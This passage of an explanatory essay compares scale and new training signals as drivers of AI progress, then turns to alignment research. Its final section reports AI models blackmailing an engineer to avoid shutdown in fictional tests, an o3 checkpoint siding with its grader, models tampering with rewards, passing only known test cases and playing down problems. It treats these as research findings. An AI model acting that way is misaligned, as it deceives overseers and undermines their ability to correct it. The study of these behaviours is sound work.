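The measurement is also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average and OpenAI made no correction, a model that was equally good at predicting each character would show a 5% higher loss. That could hide an improvement larger than the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. The change would not affect the comparison between GPT-4o, o1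 and o3 if they share a tokenizer.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden bend in OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test collection is small. The collection also consists of code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the things laboratories adjust, and a model trained on more code could improve on this test without improving equally at everything else. Anthropic's loss also fell in 2026, on different data, which makes a pure artefact less likely.

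机器之心 reports that METR found a 4- to 10-fold speed-up in loss but no comparable speed-up in the capability index. So the relation between loss and capability was no steadier in 2026 than before.

### One speed-up or two?

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. But another Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning may therefore not explain the whole acceleration, although estimates of such dates are imprecise.

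A second burst of progress, at Anthropic in late 2025, led many people to think that AI coding assistants had begun to speed up AI research. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same more than a year later. A different company was in front each time, so the leading edge did not speed up twice. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, could have caused both changes.

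Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 through three models, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026. So better pretraining may have contributed to the second acceleration, even if reinforcement learning explains the first.

### Does the training add ability?

Pachocki's word "harnessing" touches on a dispute that began in 2025. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training on checkable answers. They used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this is

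1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up as the number of attempts grew and often overtook them when it reached the hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The average score on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

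One reply is that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model outperformed the base model at every number of attempts they tested.

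Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed to solve in any number of attempts. The improvement was largest where the original model had been weakest. These results are difficult to explain if training can only bring out existing solutions, though training may still combine existing skills in new ways.

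Yue and colleagues' result is probably right about many short training runs, but less likely to hold for reinforcement learning in general. It also matters less for the critics' claims than it seems to, because Kambhampati and LeCun were writing about whether models could reliably produce correct plans and answers, and the training clearly made them more reliable. A model that gets one answer right in 256 and can't identify which one has not solved the problem. The dispute matters more for dividing credit between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If a model must already be able to produce a solution before training can reward it, better pretraining increases what reinforcement learning can achieve.

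### Better training or longer thinking?

Models trained this way also use more compute when they answer, called test-time compute, because they write out a long chain of reasoning. A developer can increase it further by letting them write more or by taking a vote among many attempts. The extra compute helps much as search does in board games, where AlphaGo Zero's network was over 2,000 Elo points stronger with search than without it.

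Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects in essays published in 2025. He compared a Claude model from before the new training with a later one, with the later model's written reasoning switched off and then on. Most of the improvement appeared only with reasoning on. He also examined OpenAI's published charts for o1. Raising the model's mathematics score by a given amount took about twice as many factors of ten in training compute as in thinking compute. For example, a gain that took 10 times as much thinking compute would take about 100 times as much training compute.

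Ord's point matters in practice because a developer pays for training once but pays for the model's thinking every time it answers. Epoch AI also reports that labs including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not keep expanding reinforcement learning as fast as they had been.

More recent measurements also suggest that written reasoning matters a great deal. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write anything before the answer. GPT-5.5, a leading model from April 2026, completed half of the tasks that take a person about three minutes. The length of task that models can do without written reasoning has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. An earlier study found that task length doubled about every six months for software tasks with written reasoning.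 Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning in writing. They regard three minutes as a lower bound, since models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when they can't.

But the effects of training and thinking time cannot be fully separated, because a model has to be able to use the extra time, which DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do through reinforcement learning. Without that training, a longer answer leaves more room for errors to accumulate, as LeCun expected. Better pretraining also reduces the need for written reasoning. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found models with lower loss can complete more tasks without it.

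### How the critics' own tests turned out

The change was most dramatic on ARC-AGI, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation reported that scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. The higher score passed the foundation's 85% threshold for its main prize, but the run used far more compute than the prize rules allowed. OpenAI had also trained the model on most of the public practice puzzles, so its scores are somewhat weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

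Chollet wrote at the time that putting more compute into GPT-4 could not have produced this result. Later evidence supports him, at least for the amounts of compute then available. GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than o3, scored only about 10%.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. Its puzzles still required working out rules from a few examples. OpenAI's publicly released o3 model scored about 3%, while people averaged 60%. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, so the gap closed in less than a year. But Gemini 3 Deep Think uses a lot of compute on each puzzle, and Chollet's original standard was how efficiently a system learns.

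ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the goal by trying things. People could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Those scores are a poor guide to the gap in December 2026, because developers have released several generations of models since, and scores on both earlier versions of the benchmark rose quickly after a slow start.

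Results on Kambhampati's planning test changed in a similar way. In September 2024, he and his colleagues tested an early version of o1, which solved 97.8% of their ordinary block puzzles, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier language model. With the disguised wording, it solved 52.8%, while the earlier models all solved less than 5%. It still solved only about 24% of puzzles that needed plans of 20 steps or more, and a conventional planning program could solve the standard puzzles perfectly in a fraction of a second.

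Reasoning in mathematics and programming belongs mainly under *new signal*. The DeepSeek comparison starts from a single pretrained model, and the loss data show large gains in reasoning with almost no change in text prediction. *Scale* is a close second, because the training needs a capable model to start from and results improve with more compute, both in training and in use. Kambhampati was right that models needed something outside themselves to check their work. He expected the checker to be present whenever the model made a plan, but much of the benefit remained when developers used it only during training. This solution is harder to apply to problems that no computer can mark, such as whether a business strategy is sound, and the evidence of rapid progress on them is weaker.

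## What the cases share and how much compute explains

The nine cases involve very different machines, and several contain more than one gap. The table gives one prominent claim for each.

| Case | Critic's claim and date | What closed or narrowed the gap | Verdict | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Pierce, 1969: typing whatever people say takes a native speaker's intelligence | Training on transcripts, eventually 680,000 hours of them | New signal, then scale | Languages with few recordings; learning from as little speech as a child hears |
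| Chess and Go | Dreyfus, 1965: programs that count out moves face a limit of principle | Faster search in chess; search and self-play in Go | Scale in chess; scale and new signal in Go | Traps that beat strong Go programs |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Hanabi, Diplomacy | Diplodocus team, 2022: self-play may fail with human partners even with infinite compute | A novelty bonus, shuffled colours, a penalty for straying from human play | New signal | Persuading people |
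| Photographs | Barbu and colleagues, 2019: the benefits of more data will level off | More varied pictures; human similarity judgements | Scale; new signal for similarity | Similarity within one category |
| Adversarial inputs | Mądry and colleagues, 2017: networks need training on the worst case | That training, in larger networks | New signal, then scale | About a quarter of attacked pictures still fool the best networks |
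| Driving | Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with a free choice of stops before 2032 | Practice in simulation, mapped service areas, remote staff | Redefined task; new signal, then scale, for rare dangers | Driving anywhere without premade maps or remote help |
| Sentences | Bar-Hillel, 1960: no imaginable program could tell which kind of "pen" a writer means | Predicting the next word in a great deal of text | Scale and new signal | Using a new word after one example |
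| Instructions and truth | Lin and colleagues, 2021: scale is less promising than a new objective | Training on human preferences | New signal, then scale | Guessing instead of admitting ignorance |
| Reasoning | LeCun, 2023: errors multiply in long answers | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers; longer reasoning | New signal, then scale | Problems that no computer can mark |

### Did the old signal reward the missing ability?

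In most of these cases, scale closed the gap if the training signal already rewarded the missing ability, and progress stalled if it did not. Training on transcripts penalises a speech recogniser for every wrong word, so more transcripts brought its accuracy close to that of professional transcribers. A Hanabi program that plays only with copies of itself is not penalised for using a code that only those copies understand, so more games would not have prepared it to play with unfamiliar partners.

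This explanation can easily become circular if the only evidence that the signal rewarded an ability is that the gap closed as models grew. A fair test needs separate evidence of what the signal rewards, and a few experiments provide it. In the ChauffeurNet experiment, doing better on the old objective did not improve driving, and in networks trained on ImageNet, it did not produce human-like similarity judgements.

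Some results don't fit well with the idea that scale helps only when the training signal rewards the missing ability. ImageNet-style labels did little to reward networks for using shape over texture, yet a very large vision transformer trained on labels came close to the human preference for shape. Waymo's imitation models had no penalty for crashing, but their failures became rarer as the models grew. An ability can apparently develop alongside something the signal does reward.

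The score in Montezuma's Revenge rewards the right ability, but too rarely for a program to learn much. Adversarial training also rewards the right ability, yet it still leaves a large gap. When a training signal rewards the missing ability, there is therefore reason to expect scale to help, but it may not be enough.

The choice of cases probably exaggerates the importance of new signals. Critics become famous for saying that the leading method cannot work in principle, and they usually say it about tasks where that method is visibly failing. Routine improvements, such as language models learning more capital cities, probably come more from scale, but they are missing from the table because no famous critic said they were impossible. The cases also overlap, since reinforcement learning helped in at least five of them. So the table cannot show how often AI progress in general needs a new signal.

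### Measuring a better method in compute

Researchers often measure an improved method by the compute it saves. Suppose the old method reaches some result with compute C, and the new method reaches the same result with C/f(C). Then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. If f(C) is 20 when C is 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method needs 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The gain can change with C. The error formulas for the imaginary post office's address-reading machine give these gains:

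| Target error | Compute needed, copying records | Compute needed, trained on deliveries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 64 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 256 | 12.6 | 20 |
| 9% | 1,024 | 16 | 64 |
| 5% | No amount is enough | 64 | No finite value |

A critic who says that compute can never help is claiming that the old method is like the one in the last row, while a critic who says only that compute would cost too much is claiming that the gain is very large but finite. Measuring the gain at an easy target, such as 12%, would not settle which claim is right.

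### The Transformer's growing advantage

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how the Transformer's gain over the LSTM (long short-term memory) changes with compute. The LSTM is an older recurrent network that carries a summary of the text forward as it reads, while a Transformer can refer back to earlier tokens directly. Both were trained on the same web text to predict the next token. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million, which is tiny by current standards.

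For each architecture, the team fitted

L − 1.9 = kC^(−α)

where L is the loss, 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, and k is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives a gain that grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

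The measurements match this. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reduce the avoidable loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much as the Transformer to reduce it to 2.5. By the fitted formula, the LSTM needed about 100 times as much compute to reach 2.5 as to reach 3.4.

Most other improvements were small. Gundlach and colleagues removed newer components from the Transformer, such as its methods for representing word order and keeping internal signals at a steady size. The exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, so these components save roughly the same fraction of compute at any scale. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

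A change in how developers divided compute between parameters and training data also mattered more at larger scale. The scaling laws of 2020 implied that parameters should grow as C^0.73 and training data only as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow at about the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to a typical budget for notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They estimated a total gain over the LSTM of 3,360. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the better division of compute a factor of 3.7. Since the factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated with logarithms:

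(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 = (2.55 + 0.57) / 3.53 = 0.88

The two changes therefore make up 88% of the gain on a log scale. Everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

The total is very uncertain, because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Varying the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% gives total gains from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent much longer learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so LSTMs might do better with more tuning. But the two changes account for most of the gain in all of the team's variations.

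Neither change gave the models a new training signal, so the sorting rule places them under architecture and the use of scale. Their effects are hard to separate because the Transformer would have saved much less compute without larger budgets, and those budgets would have achieved less with another architecture. This supports both Brooks's point that human design matters and Sutton's point that the most useful designs are those that benefit from more computation. It also means that small experiments can understate an idea's importance.

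### Crediting compute for benchmark scores

Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models, whereas Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-style MMLU test, and fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b log C + period + developer + remainder

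where y is the score and C is training compute. The period term captures improvements shared across the field, and the developer term captures each company's own methods. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left side, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

Compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but 80% to 90% at the frontier. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the best model at the start of the period, a version of Meta's Llama, and the best at the end, GPT-4.5. Shared improvements in method had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. If these were the only two factors, compute would account for 81% of the improvement on a log scale.

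Methods mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold. Efficiency also varied widely within a single company. After allowing for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Training signals may have mattered more than these results suggest. The team estimated compute as 6ND, which leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. Their data also end in early 2025, when reasoning models were still new, and the best model in the data, GPT-4.5, scored well below o3 on broader indexes. The formula has no separate term for a new training signal. If developers gave nearly all the leading models similar training on human preferences, comparing those models could not show how much that training helped.

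The results for difficult mathematics problems suggest that targeted training matters. On these problems, shared improvements were worth a factor of 11, while efficient and inefficient models differed by a factor of 186. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had worked specifically on mathematics.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), by Neil Thompson and two colleagues, attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. It also found that steady improvement took exponentially more computing power, as each extra move of lookahead did in chess.

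Such a percentage may not be the share that compute alone would have achieved. Go programs began to learn from their own games when they also received much more compute, and each change made the other more useful. Thompson also co-wrote the papers by Gundlach and by Mertens, so the three studies do not come from independent groups.

### How quickly do methods improve?

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates of how much compute better methods save each year, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The essay's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

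One common approach compares models with similar scores to see how quickly the compute needed to reach that score has fallen. With few models to compare, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

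Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the score used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured efficiency on a combination of benchmarks instead. Its main estimate, according to Epoch AI, was sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. The higher figure could reflect training that improves answers without improving text prediction, but the range is too wide to be sure.

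The Epoch AI essay argues that much of the measured progress comes from better data, including text written by other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. The larger model's outputs are also a different source of feedback, so part of this apparent efficiency gain would count as a new signal under the sorting rule.

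The choice of baseline can also change the measured rate of progress. Some recent Transformers use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design always halves the compute a Transformer needs. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models shows no further progress after the initial gain when compared with ordinary Transformers, but appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs.

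Davidson (2026) suggests in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that growing compute may only slightly exaggerate the gain from new methods when AI companies compare them with the previous year's. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the previous year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. At the previous year's budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same new methods give a 2.5-fold gain. Companies have not published the data that would show whether real gains behave this way.

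### What a fixed loss cannot measure

A gain measured at a fixed loss compares how much compute two methods need to reach that loss, so it doesn't count improvements in anything the loss leaves out. Suppose a developer uses 2% more compute to train a model on human preferences, without changing how well it predicts text. The gain at that loss is 1/1.02, or about 0.98, so the extra training looks slightly wasteful.

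The compute-equivalent gain could be very different if measured by human preferences. People preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's replies to those of a GPT-3 model over 100 times its size. If the two models had trained on similar amounts of text, the gain on this measure would be at least about 100. If training with the original objective could not produce replies that people liked as much, however much compute it used, the gain would have no finite value.

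The same problem applies to reasoning. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 was far more capable. Gundlach and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning and instruction training from their estimates. They cite a separate estimate that moving to reasoning models was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute tenfold, though reasoning models use more compute for each answer.

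Measuring benchmark scores instead of loss helps only if the benchmark tests the missing ability. Exam questions would not show whether a Hanabi program can play with unfamiliar partners or whether an image classifier can resist an adversarial attack. So compute can explain most of the improvement on a broad benchmark even if closing a particular gap required a new training signal.

### Will scale close the next gaps?

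David Silver, a leader of the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI needs a new source of training data. They think imitating people is reaching its limits, especially in mathematics, programming and science. They propose that AI systems learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in a user's sleep and heart rate instead of from ratings of its advice.

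Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that language models imitate people and have no real goal in the outside world, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would become another example of his bitter lesson, because they depend so heavily on human knowledge. His position combines scale with a new training signal. The main difficulty is that many real-world results arrive slowly and have several causes, so a system might get as little useful feedback as a beginner in Montezuma's Revenge.

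Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and later became OpenAI's chief scientist, has also questioned scaling. "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," he told Reuters, as quoted by the investment firm Foundation Capital. In a November 2025 interview, he said that AI was returning to an age of research, now with much larger computers. He was particularly concerned that models generalise much worse than people. The remaining gaps in learning speech and new words from few examples are of this kind.

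In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks Sutskever's declaration was in some ways early. Coding agents have since made experiments much easier, so Lambert expects good ideas to become more valuable relative to the ability to carry them out. He predicts rapid improvements in speed and cost, but not models that are "dramatically different in nature".

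The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, published its latest five-yearly report in November 2026. Its panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but sees shortages of data and compute ahead. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists reasoning and compute at the time of use as the new frontier. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models. Giving a model more time to reason is still a form of scale, so this forecast is partly about where developers will use their compute.

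Other evidence from 2026 suggests that progress is continuing. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that AI capability is accelerating, and that the best score on one programming benchmark rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. This is consistent with AI100, because capability can rise for reasons other than larger training runs. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is stronger evidence that text prediction has not reached its limit, though more compute may not be the main cause of the fall.

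Past predictions about scaling are another reason for caution. Even people in the field underestimated how far scaling the Transformer would go, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the AI100 report.

If compute does become scarce, better methods may not fully replace it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that progress in algorithms could slow too, because the largest gains they found depend on scale. AI systems that improve AI research might make up for this. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating on its own if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the current effect at 9%, but it appears to be rising.

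## What the record implies for alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. By that standard, the gap is still open, and researchers disagree about what would close it. Their answers resemble the ones people gave for speech, Go and driving. Some expect alignment to improve as models become more capable, some think it needs a better training signal, and others think nobody has defined the task well enough to measure progress.

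### Capability, feedback or measurement

The optimistic view is that alignment mostly follows from capability. A weak model often does harm because it misunderstands a request or fails to foresee a consequence, and a stronger model makes fewer such mistakes. Predicting text also requires some knowledge of what people want, just as it requires knowing that a suitcase must be larger than its contents. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope come close to this view in *AI is easy to control* (2023), arguing that models learn human values early, because nearly everyone shares the basic ones, and dangerous abilities later. But their argument also relies on developers' close control over training, so they don't claim that capability alone is enough.

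Other researchers think alignment lacks a trustworthy training signal. People can only reward what looks good to them, and a capable model may learn to produce whatever looks good. More training on the same feedback would then improve the wrong thing, as more self-play did in Hanabi. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worries about this kind of problem, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but thinks nobody knows how to oversee systems much smarter than their overseers.

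A different complaint is that alignment lacks a measurable task. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as "poorly defined and inconsistently measured". Speech researchers had shared recordings and an agreed way to measure errors, so they could detect small improvements. Without an equivalent, alignment researchers can't easily tell which methods work. A company can also present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

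The last two explanations overlap, because a good test can often also serve as a training signal. But developers may have a test that works well only as long as they don't train on it, or plenty of human ratings to train on without knowing whether the ratings measure alignment.

### Safety tests that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues checked how closely safety scores follow general ability:

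1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including MMLU and WinoGrande.
2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. It captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 100% if they are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models are identical except that one swaps first with second and fourth with fifth, the correlation is 80%.

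Researchers often use MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to test alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, which rates replies to 80 conversational questions, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous replies, had a 62.1% correlation. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Training compute alone predicted the two alignment scores about as well as the capability score did.

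With at most 26 models, the correlations have wide margins of error, roughly 57% to 90% for MT-Bench and 31% to 81% for Chatbot Arena. Only the MT-Bench range is entirely above the 40% that Ren and colleagues treat as low. The models also ranged from very small to fairly large, which makes a high correlation more likely than it would be among the leading models alone.

Other safety tests gave different results. TruthfulQA scores rose with capability among these chat models, although Lin and colleagues had found the opposite in 2021 for models trained only to predict text. Scores on tests of social bias mostly did not rise. On tests of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more. Ren and colleagues found that researchers could not reliably predict which test scores would correlate with capability.

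Part of this supports the optimistic view. MT-Bench scores had a 64.2% correlation with capability even among models without chat training, and some of the best of these models outscored many chat models. A capable model can apparently give replies that people like without much training on human preferences. But people like competent replies, so a model that wrote better code would score higher on these tests whether or not it became more trustworthy. The scores are weak evidence of what a model would do if it could get a better result by deceiving someone.

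Tests built around such conflicts give the optimistic view less support. Anthropic's tests put models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this sort of misbehaviour than Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation. One pair of models cannot establish a trend, but it shows that a more capable model is not always better behaved.

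### When o3 sided with its grader

Late in its training, an OpenAI model was asked for a random odd number. The input also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It understood the request, so a better understanding would not have helped.

The example comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which investigates deceptive behaviour in AI. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. Looking for it in a model's written reasoning is unreliable, because a model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs and measured what happened:

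1. They wrote articles, news stories and textbook passages in which the grader rewards one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

The grader gap is

rate(grader prefers the style) − rate(leadership prefers the style)

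where the other party always prefers the opposite. If the copies use the style in 70% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If both follow the leadership to the same degree, the gap is −40, and if they ignore both parties, it is zero.

The two preferences have to conflict. If the documents had mentioned only the grader's preference, a model might have adopted the style because it assumed that users wanted it too, or because it had read so much about it.

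Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve ability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gaps stayed near zero. So the training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

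The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The late version was much more likely than the early one to be honest or dishonest depending on which it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model benefits from falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

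To check the method, the team applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks. That model had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 before the training. A weaker form of cheating changed the gap far less. The method therefore seems to detect something real, though an ordinary model can also have a sizeable gap on this test, as the 33 points show. The o3 results come from a single run, and OpenAI gives its released models safety training, so the size of the effect in products is unknown.

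This supports the training-signal explanation more strongly than the overoptimised reward models of 2022 do, where the problem was that the grader made mistakes. A reward-seeking model could cause problems even with a perfect grader, because it might behave differently when it doesn't expect to be graded. Correcting its misbehaviour may only teach it more about what the grader rewards.

Other work finds that such graders are often far from perfect. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four games with hidden loopholes, including one where they could tamper with the reward and one where they graded their own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems in real use try to score well by writing code that passes only the known test cases and by playing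 down problems in their work.

### Why more varied training might make it worse

More varied data helped with unusual photographs, new combinations of words and simulated traffic, but *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that variety also has a drawback. In the paper's mathematical framework, spreading the same amount of reinforcement learning over more kinds of task favours strategies that work in all of them, such as seeking reward.

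For example, suppose a strategy becomes 10% more common in each round in which it earns a reward, and reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than each of the habits suited to particular tasks. After 100 rounds on one kind of task, reward-seeking and the habit suited to that task have grown equally, so reward-seeking is still 1,000 times rarer. If the 100 rounds are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each specialised habit earns a reward in only ten rounds and becomes 2.6 times as common. Reward-seeking earns a reward in all 100 rounds and becomes nearly 14,000 times as common, which makes it about five times as common as any one of the habits.

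*Physics of RL*, an essay with a similar toy model, finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety by a fixed factor is enough to compensate.

These predictions come from simplified mathematics. A general habit of doing what users intend would also work across many tasks, so training on varied tasks could favour that habit instead if the rewards were accurate. But where the rewards are wrong, only reward-seeking still earns high reward. The predictions therefore depend on how many training tasks have flaws and how often models find them.

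### Training on reasons as well as actions

*Teaching Claude Why* is the best evidence that developers can improve the training signal for alignment without a perfect grader. Kutasov and colleagues set out to reduce the blackmail and sabotage that Claude 4 models had shown in fictional dilemmas. They think the models misbehaved because their safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the dilemmas let them act with software tools. The models seem to have relied on text about AI systems in their training data, including science fiction, in situations that safety training did not cover. They misbehaved more when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude.

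The obvious remedy was to train on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues compared several versions of this with training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over three tests.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
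|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with replies that discuss ethics and values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of such replies | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row achieved little, even though the model behaved well in all of them. Adding reasons made a large difference. The advice conversations looked very different from the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten each piece to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

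One plausible explanation is that the same good action is consistent with many rules. A model trained just on stories of characters refusing to commit sabotage could learn to avoid sabotage only in stories of that type. Explaining why sabotage is wrong eliminates some of these narrower rules, much as repainting ImageNet's pictures ruled out texture as a shortcut.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the improvement carried over to separate audits of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits, while training on the advice conversations did better. Two released models show the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Fixing the behaviour on one test could therefore have hidden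 a wider problem.

Training on plain documents also had some success. Training on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always erodes alignment.

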